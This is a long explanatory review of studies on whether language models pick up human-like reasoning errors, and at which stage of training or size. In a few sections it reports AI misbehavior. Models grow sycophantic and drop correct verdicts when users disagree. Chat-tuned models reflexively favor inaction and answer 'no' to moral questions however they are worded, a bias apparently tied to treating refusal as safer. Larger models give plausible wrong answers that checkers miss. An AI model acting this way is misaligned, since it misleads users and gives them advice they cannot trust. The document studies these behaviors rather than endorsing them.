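If tuning raises a model's bias score, the model may have learned the bias from the tuning data, or tuning may have brought out something the base model had already learned. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these explanations by swapping the tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google. The developers of both models had published their training data and methods.

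The two models had responded differently to their original tuning. T5's scores for certainty and belief all rose, but two of OLMo's three fell:

| OLMo-7B | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| After tuning | −0.13 | −0.32 | 0.53 |

Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always make a model's biases more human-like. OLMo's belief scores may not reflect belief, because a model that just called more arguments about real things invalid would get a negative score on valid arguments and a positive one on invalid arguments, as OLMo did. Flan-T5's two positive scores fit human belief bias better.

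The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers tuned each base model on its own instruction data three times, changing only the random seed. The seed affects the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters that tuning adds.
2. They tuned each base model on the other model's data, again with three seeds. OLMo's data, Tulu 2, consists of conversations, while T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They cut Flan to 350,000 examples to match the size of Tulu 2.
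3. They measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models and the two original tuned models. Thirty of the biases came from a collection of workplace decisions, with 200 scenarios for each. The other two were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments.
4. They treated each model's scores as a point in space and tested whether the points formed clearer groups by base model or by tuning data.

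If the biases came from the tuning data, models tuned on the same dataset should have ended up with similar biases. If they came from pretraining, the similarity should have been between models that shared a pretrained base.

The first step showed that chance affects the bias scores. OLMo's scores for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds, so a single tuning run could have shown either a strong bias or its opposite. Averaging over the seeds helped, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

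The researchers measured the grouping partly with the silhouette score, which is near 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap:

| Grouping | Using 32 bias scores | Using 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By an automatic method | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping the models by base model worked better than grouping them by tuning data on every measure of quality in the study. The automatic method, which had no information about how the models were trained, also separated them almost perfectly by base model using the scenario scores.

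But the groups overlapped a lot. On the 32 bias scores, models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, and models with the same tuning data were about 4% closer to each other than to models with different tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their results show that the base model mattered more than the instruction data, but much of the variation came from neither.

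Belief bias on valid arguments gives the clearest example:

| Belief score, valid arguments | Average with Tulu 2 | Average with Flan | Range over six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.31 to −0.06 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.11 |

The dataset made almost no difference, and all six runs of each model scored on the same side of zero. The certainty effect was less consistent. OLMo averaged about zero when tuned on its own data, and one of those runs scored 0.16.

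The researchers chose these two biases because OLMo and T5 moved in opposite directions on them. They left out belief bias on invalid arguments, where both models became more human-like. This choice favors pretraining as the explanation, though it affects only two of the 32 biases.

The method may also have understated the effect of tuning. To save computation, the researchers used low-rank tuning, which trains a small number of added parameters rather than all of the model's parameters. Their versions of T5 made most of the expected gains on a test of general knowledge. But on valid arguments, the versions tuned on Flan averaged 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the original Flan-T5.

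Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B made by other teams. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by tuning data. But each base had only three models, and there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect result could not reach the usual 5% threshold for significance.

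The swap experiment used models with no more than 11 billion parameters and did not test RLHF separately. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so a difference in their biases could come from the architecture instead of the pretraining text.

The biases that models inherit from pretraining are also not always human-like. For OLMo tuned on its own data, 18 of the 32 averages were too close to zero to count as biases by the study's threshold, and five of the other 14 ran opposite to the human bias. For example, people tend to overvalue things they own, but OLMo scored −0.55 on that test.

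### How both results can be true

The 2023 and 2025 findings are compatible if pretraining leaves tendencies that don't show until tuning makes the model answer questions properly. The two base models scored close to zero on valid arguments. After tuning on either dataset, OLMo's score was negative and T5's was positive, so the base model determined the direction of the bias that tuning made visible.

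Mistral's behavior supports this account, since it showed the certainty effect without tuning once its prompt included example questions. In the idealized formula for RLHF, the result also depends on both stages, because ratings multiply the model's starting odds. But hidden tendencies are hard to confirm if their only sign is the model's behavior after tuning.

### Omission bias in chat models

Another comparison suggests that tuning a model for chat can add a bias or greatly strengthen an existing one. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, a human tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would do more good.

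The first of four studies described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 people and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. The models favored inaction more often than people did. The second study reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic, and the third used everyday problems from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The models showed strong omission bias, a preference for inaction, in both.

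The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people did not share. If "Should I report this?" and "Should I keep quiet about this?" both get a "no", the advice reverses with the wording. The same models therefore had both an exaggerated human bias and a non-human one, and testing only for known human biases would have missed the second.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases strongly, but the base version did not. Neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Since Centaur was also tuned, the cause was probably something specific to chat tuning.

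Maier blames training on what a company and its users consider good behavior. This is plausible because "no" may often look like the safer advice. But comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

### Following one model through each stage

Some developers now release versions of a model from several points in its training. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 models go through pretraining, instruction tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate preference model.

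In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,442 requests, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", to OLMo 3 7B 30 times each. They counted a request as biased if more than 65% of the answers were the same. They then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the model still favored the same answer.

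The share of biased requests rose at every stage, from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Almost all the increase came from favorites that depended on the wording of the request. The share of requests with a favorite that stayed the same after rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, and the more consistently a favorite held across rewordings, the more likely it was to match the base model's. That fits the idea that pretraining produces the most stable tendencies.

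Choosing the monarch butterfly every time isn't a reasoning error. But if tuning narrowed the answers to reasoning problems in the same way, it would act like a lower temperature, making a fallacy more common only where it was already the most likely answer.

The content of the preference data also matters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias toward harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias stayed flat through instruction tuning and jumped at DPO. A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without acquiring it. The Instruct model's preference data ranked chat replies, while the Think model's contrasted strong and weak reasoning. DPO does not create this bias by itself, so a similar study of fallacies would need to examine what the preferred answers contain.

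The largest study of this kind, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), tested 741 model versions from 30 lines of development for sycophancy. Each test began with a short account of a moral situation, such as someone giving peanut cookies to a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict so every version started from the same position. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. The researchers measured how much more often the model dropped its verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

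In most model lines, models already gave in to users before post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining. Yang and colleagues had found something similar in three models. The measure of giving in typically rose or fell by 0.11 between the base model and the released one. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until instruction tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

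The OLMo 3 result makes it harder to tell which stage is responsible. When developers mix instruction examples into pretraining, a bias in the base model may still come from those examples. A newer base model is therefore a poor stand-in for one trained only on ordinary text.

Huang and Cai also found that post-training mostly determined which questions a model gave in on. They scored how well the pattern of questions an earlier version gave in on predicted the released model's pattern, where 0 means it added nothing to the prediction and 1 means it predicted perfectly. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, versions from pretraining scored at most 0.15, compared with 0.53 after instruction tuning and 0.92 after DPO.

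This seems to contradict the 2025 swap, where the base model mattered more than the tuning data. But the base model accounted for only a modest part of the differences there, so tuning could still have mattered. The swap also used only instruction tuning, whereas much of the final pattern in Huang and Cai's models appeared during preference training. A model's overall tendency toward bias could come mostly from its base model, even if later training determines which questions trigger it.

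A bias that appears during RLHF could also come from the preference model's own pretraining, even if the raters did not share it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that preference models built on Llama favored words about agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Gemma favored words about connection with others. Training on more preference data narrowed the gap, but for some models it was still striking after more than 630,000 comparisons.

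None of these stage-by-stage studies tests a classic fallacy such as the card problem or the Linda problem. They show that training can change biases at several stages, but they don't show at which stage a model learns the fallacy of inferring a queen from an ace.

### Tuned models are worse at predicting people

A much broader comparison is evidence that tuning doesn't make models more human-like in general. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. They gave models the transcripts and measured the probability each model assigned to what a person did next.

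Base models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families predicted people's behavior better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The difference was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Newer Qwen base models predicted behavior better than older ones, but the loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

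A model can become worse at predicting people's answers by committing a fallacy more often than they do. In the earlier example, 60% of people commit the fallacy, and a base model that matches them has an average penalty of 0.67. If tuning raises the model's probability of committing the fallacy to 96%, the penalty rises to 1.31.

Binz and colleagues checked whether this kind of overconfidence could explain their whole result. If it did, the tuned models' most likely answers should have matched people's responses at least as often as before tuning. They matched less often, so some of those answers must have moved away from what people did. The researchers suggest that training for correct reasoning may overwrite human biases that base models had picked up, though they did not test this directly.

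Tuning can also have the opposite effect, as it did with Centaur, the model that showed neither bias in the study of moral advice. Its developers trained it to predict human responses, and its predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, even in experiments it had not seen.

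## Do other tests show human-like errors growing or shrinking with size?

On several tests, human-like errors became more common as models grew, then less common in the largest or newest ones. A likely reason is that the trick in a problem can mislead a model only once the model can interpret the problem fairly well. This explains only some of the results, and many of the comparisons are between models that differ in training as well as size.

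### Intuitive errors that rose and then fell

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) found the clearest rise and fall in human-like errors. The study gave 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, the number of bats in a cave doubles every day and the cave is full after 60 days. When was it half full? The right answer is 59 days, but the obvious one is 30.

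The researchers wrote 50 new versions of each of three kinds of puzzle, because the models had probably seen the famous versions. They separated the tempting answer, which they called intuitive, from all other errors:

| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error | Fallacy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 25% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
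| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |

The fallacy rate and the fallacy share both rose steeply and then fell. The fallacy shares and most of the figures for other errors can be calculated from the published percentages.

Models smaller than curie made the intuitive error less than 5% of the time, but only because they could rarely parse the puzzles. GPT-1, for example, answered one with "a lot". Even curie's correct answers seem accidental, since nearly all were on puzzles that a model can solve by repeating the most frequent number in the question.

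A second test used 50 questions that each contained a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when it was Noah who took them. If a model accepted the assumption, the researchers asked it a separate question about the relevant fact, to rule out errors caused by missing knowledge. They counted the error as intuitive only if the model answered that question correctly. Text-davinci-003 made the intuitive error on 72% of the questions. It got 18% right, compared with 74% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4.

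The rise from curie to the larger davinci models is consistent with an effect of size. The fall is harder to attribute to size, because the model behind ChatGPT may have been smaller than text-davinci-003. ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, which helped a little. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, but GPT-3.5's did not change significantly.

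Training on similar puzzles could also explain the fall. Text-davinci-003's accuracy on one kind of puzzle rose from 2% to 92% after it was given two solved examples. Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate about the cause.

### Why errors might rise before they fall

Suppose a model understands a fraction u of the problems well enough to feel the pull of the tempting answer, and gets past it on a fraction r of those. If it never gives the tempting answer to a problem it doesn't understand, then

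fallacy rate = u × (1 − r)

Here are three imaginary models:

| | Understands (u) | Avoids the trap (r) | Fallacy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Large | 100% | 90% | 10% |

The small and large models have the same fallacy rate for opposite reasons. The rate rises from small to medium and falls from medium to large, so a study that compared only two neighboring sizes would find that fallacies either grow or shrink with ability, depending on which two it chose.

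On a test with only two possible answers, a model that guesses will pick the tempting one half the time, so its fallacy rate starts at about 50% instead of near zero. Every wrong answer is the tempting one, so the fallacy share is 100% for any model that makes errors, and only the fallacy rate can change.

### Tests on which larger models did worse

Researchers call it inverse scaling when accuracy falls as models get larger. (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the term to accuracy that falls with longer reasoning.)

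In an early test, *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked models 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. According to OpenAI, the best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues had expected this from models trained to imitate human text, and thought that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

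This result supports the idea that models copy mistakes from text, but it is weaker evidence about fallacies. A misconception is a false belief, which someone can hold without reasoning badly. The people in the study also avoided most of the false answers, so these weren't mistakes nearly everyone makes.

The test is now unreliable for newer models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the test's questions have leaked into training data. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) offers a cleaned subset of the questions because superficial features of the answers can reveal which ones are true.

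McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, held a public contest to find more tasks of this kind. They received 99 entries, tested models whose training compute differed by a factor of about 100,000, and gave prizes to 11 entries. Most of the winning tasks have little to do with human fallacies. In one, the model only has to repeat a sentence without correcting a typo. Crowd workers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

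McKenzie and colleagues attributed only one of the 11, Modus Tollens, to models imitating human mistakes. In a typical problem, the model must judge whether "John doesn't have a pet" follows from "If John has a pet, he has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog." It does follow, but in most model families the small models got nearly all such problems right and the large ones got nearly all wrong.

However, the correct answer to all 1,236 problems was "yes". A small model that answered "yes" every time would get a perfect score without following the argument, so the fall in accuracy may partly reflect a change in the models' preference for "yes" or "no". The crowd workers also accepted 98.8% of the official answers, so few people would have made the large models' mistake here, although people have more trouble with this form of argument in other experiments.

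Another winning task, Hindsight Neglect, resembles the human habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. In one problem, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5, and the model must judge whether he made the right decision. He didn't, because a player would lose $46.70 on average.

The prompt began with ten solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model could take the question to be whether the player won. Small models guessed, while larger ones picked up the misleading pattern and did worse than chance. The models may have learned this error from the examples rather than from human writing.

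Both trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then recovered on six tasks, including Modus Tollens and Hindsight Neglect, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. None of those four tested a classic human fallacy, and adding one solved example to the prompt stopped or reversed the decline on all of them. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and did well on Hindsight Neglect.

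Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, and that small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the real task. This explanation is much like the account of tempting puzzles, but they didn't test it. They also warn that accuracy can recover in larger models and still be poor. On Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM model was still less accurate than the smallest.

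### Better logic with some fallacies left over

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* separates the effects of size and tuning better than most studies, because its main comparison uses four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with no tuning after pretraining. The researchers wrote 30 versions of each of the 64 possible syllogisms, using unrelated terms such as "hunters" and "swimmers" so that belief wouldn't affect the answers. They told the models to think step by step and compared the results with those of 139 people.

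Twenty-seven of the 64 syllogisms have a valid conclusion. People got about 50% of these right, while the best model got about 75%. Larger models generally did better, although the largest did slightly worse than the second largest.

But the larger models were also somewhat more susceptible to the fallacies people commit. For example, given the premises "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% correctly conclude that some chemists are not artists. On syllogisms of this form, the models' accuracy could fall as they got larger, even though they became more logical overall.

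The comparison with people also leaves out the other 37 syllogisms, for which the right answer is "nothing follows". The models almost never gave that answer. If the best model got all 37 wrong, its accuracy over the full set would be about 32%. People are also reluctant to give that answer, but much less so. The researchers found that the models could give it when asked in a different way, so the prompt was part of the cause.

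The terms in these problems were deliberately unrelated, but the subject of an argument also affects how models answer. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested people and models on syllogisms, simple inferences and Wason's card task. Both reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem supported the logical answer. This effect requires some knowledge of the world, so it should appear as models improve. It may not disappear later, because larger models also encode more information about what is believable.

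### Cognitive biases in newer models

Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring and framing. One example is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The second sounds better, but more of that surgeon's patients die. Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%, and larger models tended to have lower rates.

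The improvement varied a lot from one bias to another. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, gave biased answers to 74% of the framing questions, while the newer phi-4, which has 14 billion, did so on 18%. On questions about interpreting an ambiguous situation, the rate rose slightly, from 33% for Phi-3.5-mini to 38% for phi-4. Phi-4 had a slightly lower average rate of biased answers than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B-preview, so size isn't the only factor.

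The paper is unclear about how much size helps. Its abstract says that models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but its introduction gives 39.5% as the maximum size of the reduction.

Two weaknesses in the scoring could distort the trend. Irrelevant answers counted as resistance to bias, which may have made weak models look less biased than they were. The study also counted some reasonable preferences as biases, such as a cautious choice of a guaranteed 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average.

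*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied whether a model's earlier verdicts influence its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. In the most lopsided cases, 90% of those earlier answers were the same.

Temkit measured the effect by dividing the average shift in a model's answers by how much those shifts varied. By this measure, the effect was half as large in GPT-5.2 (0.17) as in the small GPT-4.1 Nano (0.34). The three sizes of Claude scored 0.22, 0.18 and 0.17, which is too small a difference to establish a trend. There were also exceptions:

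- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more affected than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.27 against 0.18), although Temkit had less data for both.
- Alibaba's Qwen3 4B shifted away from its earlier verdicts instead of toward them.
- Qwen3.5 4B, one of the smallest models, showed no significant effect.

The effect was more than twice as large on questions where a model's answers varied even without earlier verdicts. Larger models might therefore do better only because their answers vary on fewer questions, and earlier verdicts might sway them just as much on those questions.

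It is also unclear how human-like this error is. Temkit didn't test people. Even an equal mix of earlier answers pushed the models toward "no", whereas people are known for saying "yes" too often.

### Larger models that approve weak research

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found an error that grew with model size. The researchers took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and removed the results. They asked models to judge whether each planned experiment was sound, then compared the verdicts with the scores that the conference's reviewers had given the full papers.

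Among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the share of weak proposals that the model caught fell from 31.0% with 2 billion parameters to 19.2% with 35 billion. But the 122-billion version caught 26.6%, and the larger models were also much better at recognizing strong proposals:

| Qwen3.5 model | Weak proposals approved | Strong proposals approved | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 69.0% | 71.8% | 2.8 |
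| 27B | 76.4% | 92.5% | 16.1 |
| 35B | 80.8% | 92.8% | 12.0 |
| 122B | 73.4% | 90.6% | 17.2 |

The smallest model approved weak and strong proposals almost equally often, so it was close to guessing. The 35B model was more lenient but also better at telling them apart. This looks like the first part of a rise and fall, with a slight recovery in the largest model. Parameter count is a rough measure of size here because the 35B model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time.

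Tuning does not seem to have caused the leniency. The 35B base model caught 19.0% of the weak proposals, almost the same as the tuned version. The prompt had a much larger effect. Across 12 models from several developers, telling them to assume a proposal was weak unless it was clearly strong cut approval of weak proposals from 74.0% to 19.9%. It also cut approval of strong ones from 91.8% to 36.2%.

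Leniency is only loosely a human-like fallacy. People can be too generous to a weak idea, but nobody has shown that they typically are with these proposals. Twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, and the published percentages imply that they called 241 unsound. The conference reviewers' scores put only 208 of the same proposals in the weak group. If anything, the researchers were stricter than the reviewers, and the models were more lenient than both.

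### Consistent and random errors

A model that has picked up a fallacy should make the same mistake nearly every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by asking each question at least 30 times. They split the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias here means a consistent tendency to give particular wrong answers, and variance means random changes from one attempt to the next. For example, a model that always answers B when the answer is C has only bias, while one that picks a different answer each time has mostly variance.

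They applied this to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, on a general knowledge test. Accuracy improved with size on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, the errors tended to become more random, although that trend was noisy.

If the same is true of reasoning problems, larger models might have a higher fallacy share on easy problems without a higher fallacy rate. But a consistent error isn't necessarily human-like, and Hägele and colleagues did not compare the models' wrong answers with people's.

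Larger models can also make more errors because they try to answer more questions, as Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while larger and more heavily tuned ones were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. People checking the answers often missed these errors on difficult questions. This resembles the rising part of the pattern, in which a model goes from giving no real answer to giving a convincing wrong one, but a plausible wrong answer isn't always the one people would give.

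### Where the account fits and where it doesn't

The rise-and-fall account fits the number puzzles, the questions with false assumptions and Hindsight Neglect. In each, weak models guess or give odd answers, better ones fall for the trap, and at least some later models avoid it. Whether Modus Tollens fits is doubtful, because small models could get it right just by saying "yes".

The account is harder to reconcile with results on the fallacies that ETR predicts. Intuitive errors on the number puzzles fell from 80% with text-davinci-003 to 15% with the ChatGPT model. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica found that the number of fallacies nearly doubled between the same two models, or close versions of them. The newer model seems better at avoiding one kind of trap but worse at avoiding another, which suggests that avoiding traps is not one general skill.

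One possible reason is that number puzzles are easier to check. A model or a person can test the answer "30 days" by doubling the number of bats from that day on, but the card problem has no similar check to reveal a mistake. Another possible reason is that the number puzzles are famous and many web pages explain them.

Other results also show no fall in human-like errors. The order of terms in a syllogism affected all four sizes of PaLM 2 somewhat more than it affected people, with no clear trend by size. In the study of 38 models, higher-rated models did not have a significantly lower fallacy rate.

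A supporter of the account could say that these models are still on the rising part of the curve. This is hard to disprove because the account doesn't predict when the fall should begin. A better test would measure understanding separately, as Hagendorff and colleagues did when they checked whether a model had learned the fact it overlooked. For the card problem, a researcher could ask whether a hand with an ace, a king and a jack, but no queen, fits both statements. A model that answers yes but still concludes that there must be a queen has understood enough to avoid the error.

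## Does training models to reason at length remove the fallacies?

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica expected better models to make more human-like mistakes because they assumed that improving a model meant matching human common sense more closely. Developers now also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which rewards a correct answer even if almost nobody would have given it. This training should remove fallacies from the models' answers to the kinds of problems it covers. There is much less evidence that it improves other kinds of judgment.

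### A target other than human judgment

The formula for RLHF shows what changes. Suppose a program replaces the raters and gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the fallacy a score of 0. With the same penalty for moving away from the starting model,

new odds of the fallacy = old odds × exp(−1/β)

The multiplier is below 1 for every value of β, so in this idealized setting the training can only make the fallacy rarer. With β = 0.5, a fallacy rate of 30% falls to about 5%. Under RLHF, the rate could rise instead if most raters preferred the fallacy.

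The 2023 hypothesis is about models that approximate common sense more closely, so a reasoning model that stopped making human mistakes would not strictly refute it. But the hypothesis would then be little help in predicting the errors of models that developers train mainly to be correct. Such models can now prove mathematical results that no human text contained. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) cites one such result from OpenAI, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* (2026).

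However, a program that checks only the final answer also rewards a bad rule that happens to give the right answer, as the ETR rule does with modus ponens. To discourage such a rule, the training has to include problems where it gives the wrong answer. Mathematics probably supplies many of these, since overlooking a case often invalidates a proof, but a model trained on them may still not check every case when the question is about a magazine subscription.

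Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found signs of this change of target. They gave 200 short arguments to four reasoning models and three other models. For some of the arguments, textbook logic and everyday judgment give different answers. For example, most people would accept "you may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake", but it is invalid in standard logic. The argument "2 + 2 does not equal 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" is valid in standard logic but sounds absurd.

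The reasoning models were nearly perfect when logic and everyday judgment agreed. When the two conflicted, they tended to follow logic, and they accepted almost every argument like the one about the blue car. Models without reasoning training often matched everyday judgment better when told to think step by step, even when they shared a base model with a reasoning model. This suggests that the difference came from the training, not just from writing out the steps. The researchers assigned the labels for everyday judgment themselves and did not test ordinary people. Still, the result fits Binz and colleagues' finding that reasoning models predict people's responses less well than base models do.

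### Famous puzzles in disguise

Avena and colleagues report that the latest models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests. That may be less reassuring than it sounds, because in their main experiment average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises but 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. They tested models from eight companies, with and without reasoning, and asked each question four times. The best setup, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, got 84% on the counterintuitive set.

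They also disguised well-known paradoxes by putting the same mathematics in a different story. The models were almost perfect on most of the original versions, but their accuracy fell by an average of more than 20% on the disguised ones. It fell most for models without reasoning.

One altered version of the Monty Hall puzzle reverses the answer. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another door that has no prize, and switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In the new version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, and it is the wrong one. The contestant should now stay, because the first door is twice as likely to hide the wanted sheep as the car. If it hides the wanted sheep, the host was certain to reveal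 the other one, but if it hides the car, there was only a 50% chance of that.

Several models said to switch, which is the correct answer to the famous puzzle. People who haven't seen it usually think that switching makes no difference. So these models seem to have erred by recalling the solution to a different problem, which is hardly a human-like fallacy in the sense used here.

The disguised versions may also have required more thought than the originals. The researchers left one out of the comparison for this reason, but smaller differences could remain in the others. Some stronger models recognized the original puzzle despite the disguise, which may have made the disguised versions easier for them. The study reports accuracy without separating human-like errors from others, so it can't show whether the fallacy rate or the fallacy share changed.

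Reasoning did not clearly protect models against a mistaken user. Accuracy fell by 11% relative to the original score when the prompt included a typical human wrong answer as the user's opinion, and by 34% when it instead included a wrong answer and explanation written by another model.

### Conjunctions, cards and believable conclusions

Results on tests of the conjunction rule can also depend heavily on wording. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never broke the rule on 50 English items. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it on 5% and Mistral Large on 10%.

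*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns choices and probabilities without writing any text. Its developer trained it for accuracy by matching those probabilities to real outcomes. Jev answered a classic problem of the Linda type correctly 500 times out of 500, but got an edited version wrong all 500 times. Across 30 new scenarios, it chose the impossible answer in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. Training for accuracy does not guarantee that a model will apply a simple rule to new cases, though we can't tell from one unusual model how much written reasoning would have helped.

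*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested newer models on a less familiar rule of probability. For example, a model might see a news source's track record and estimate the chance that the source's latest claim is true. In separate conversations, it would estimate the chance that the source is careful, how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful, and how likely it is if the source is careless. Combining those answers should give the first estimate. The two figures differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

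Models that reasoned at greater length did not give more consistent answers. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. If the models had all inherited the same human bias, they should also have erred in the same direction, but they did not. On average, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave higher figures when asked directly than its other answers implied, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower ones.

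Wason's card task gives a more human-looking result. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared arbitrary rules about letters and numbers with rules about duties, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". People do much better on duties, and fewer than 10% get the arbitrary version right. The reasoning models had the same advantage:

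| Reasoning model | Correct on duties | Correct on arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |

The larger model in each family did better on both kinds of rule. All four models were far more accurate than people on arbitrary rules, so their fallacy rate must be lower too. People tend to pick the cards the rule names, even when the word "not" makes those cards wrong. But when these models chose an unnecessary card on an arbitrary rule, it was more often one the rule didn't name.

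Asking a model to write out its reasoning does not reliably remove belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to work through syllogisms step by step, and to ignore whether the statements were plausible, often still judged them by plausibility. Training a model to reason may work better than prompting it to. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. But the bias almost disappeared in Qwen3-32B with extended thinking when the problems involved general rules with exceptions.

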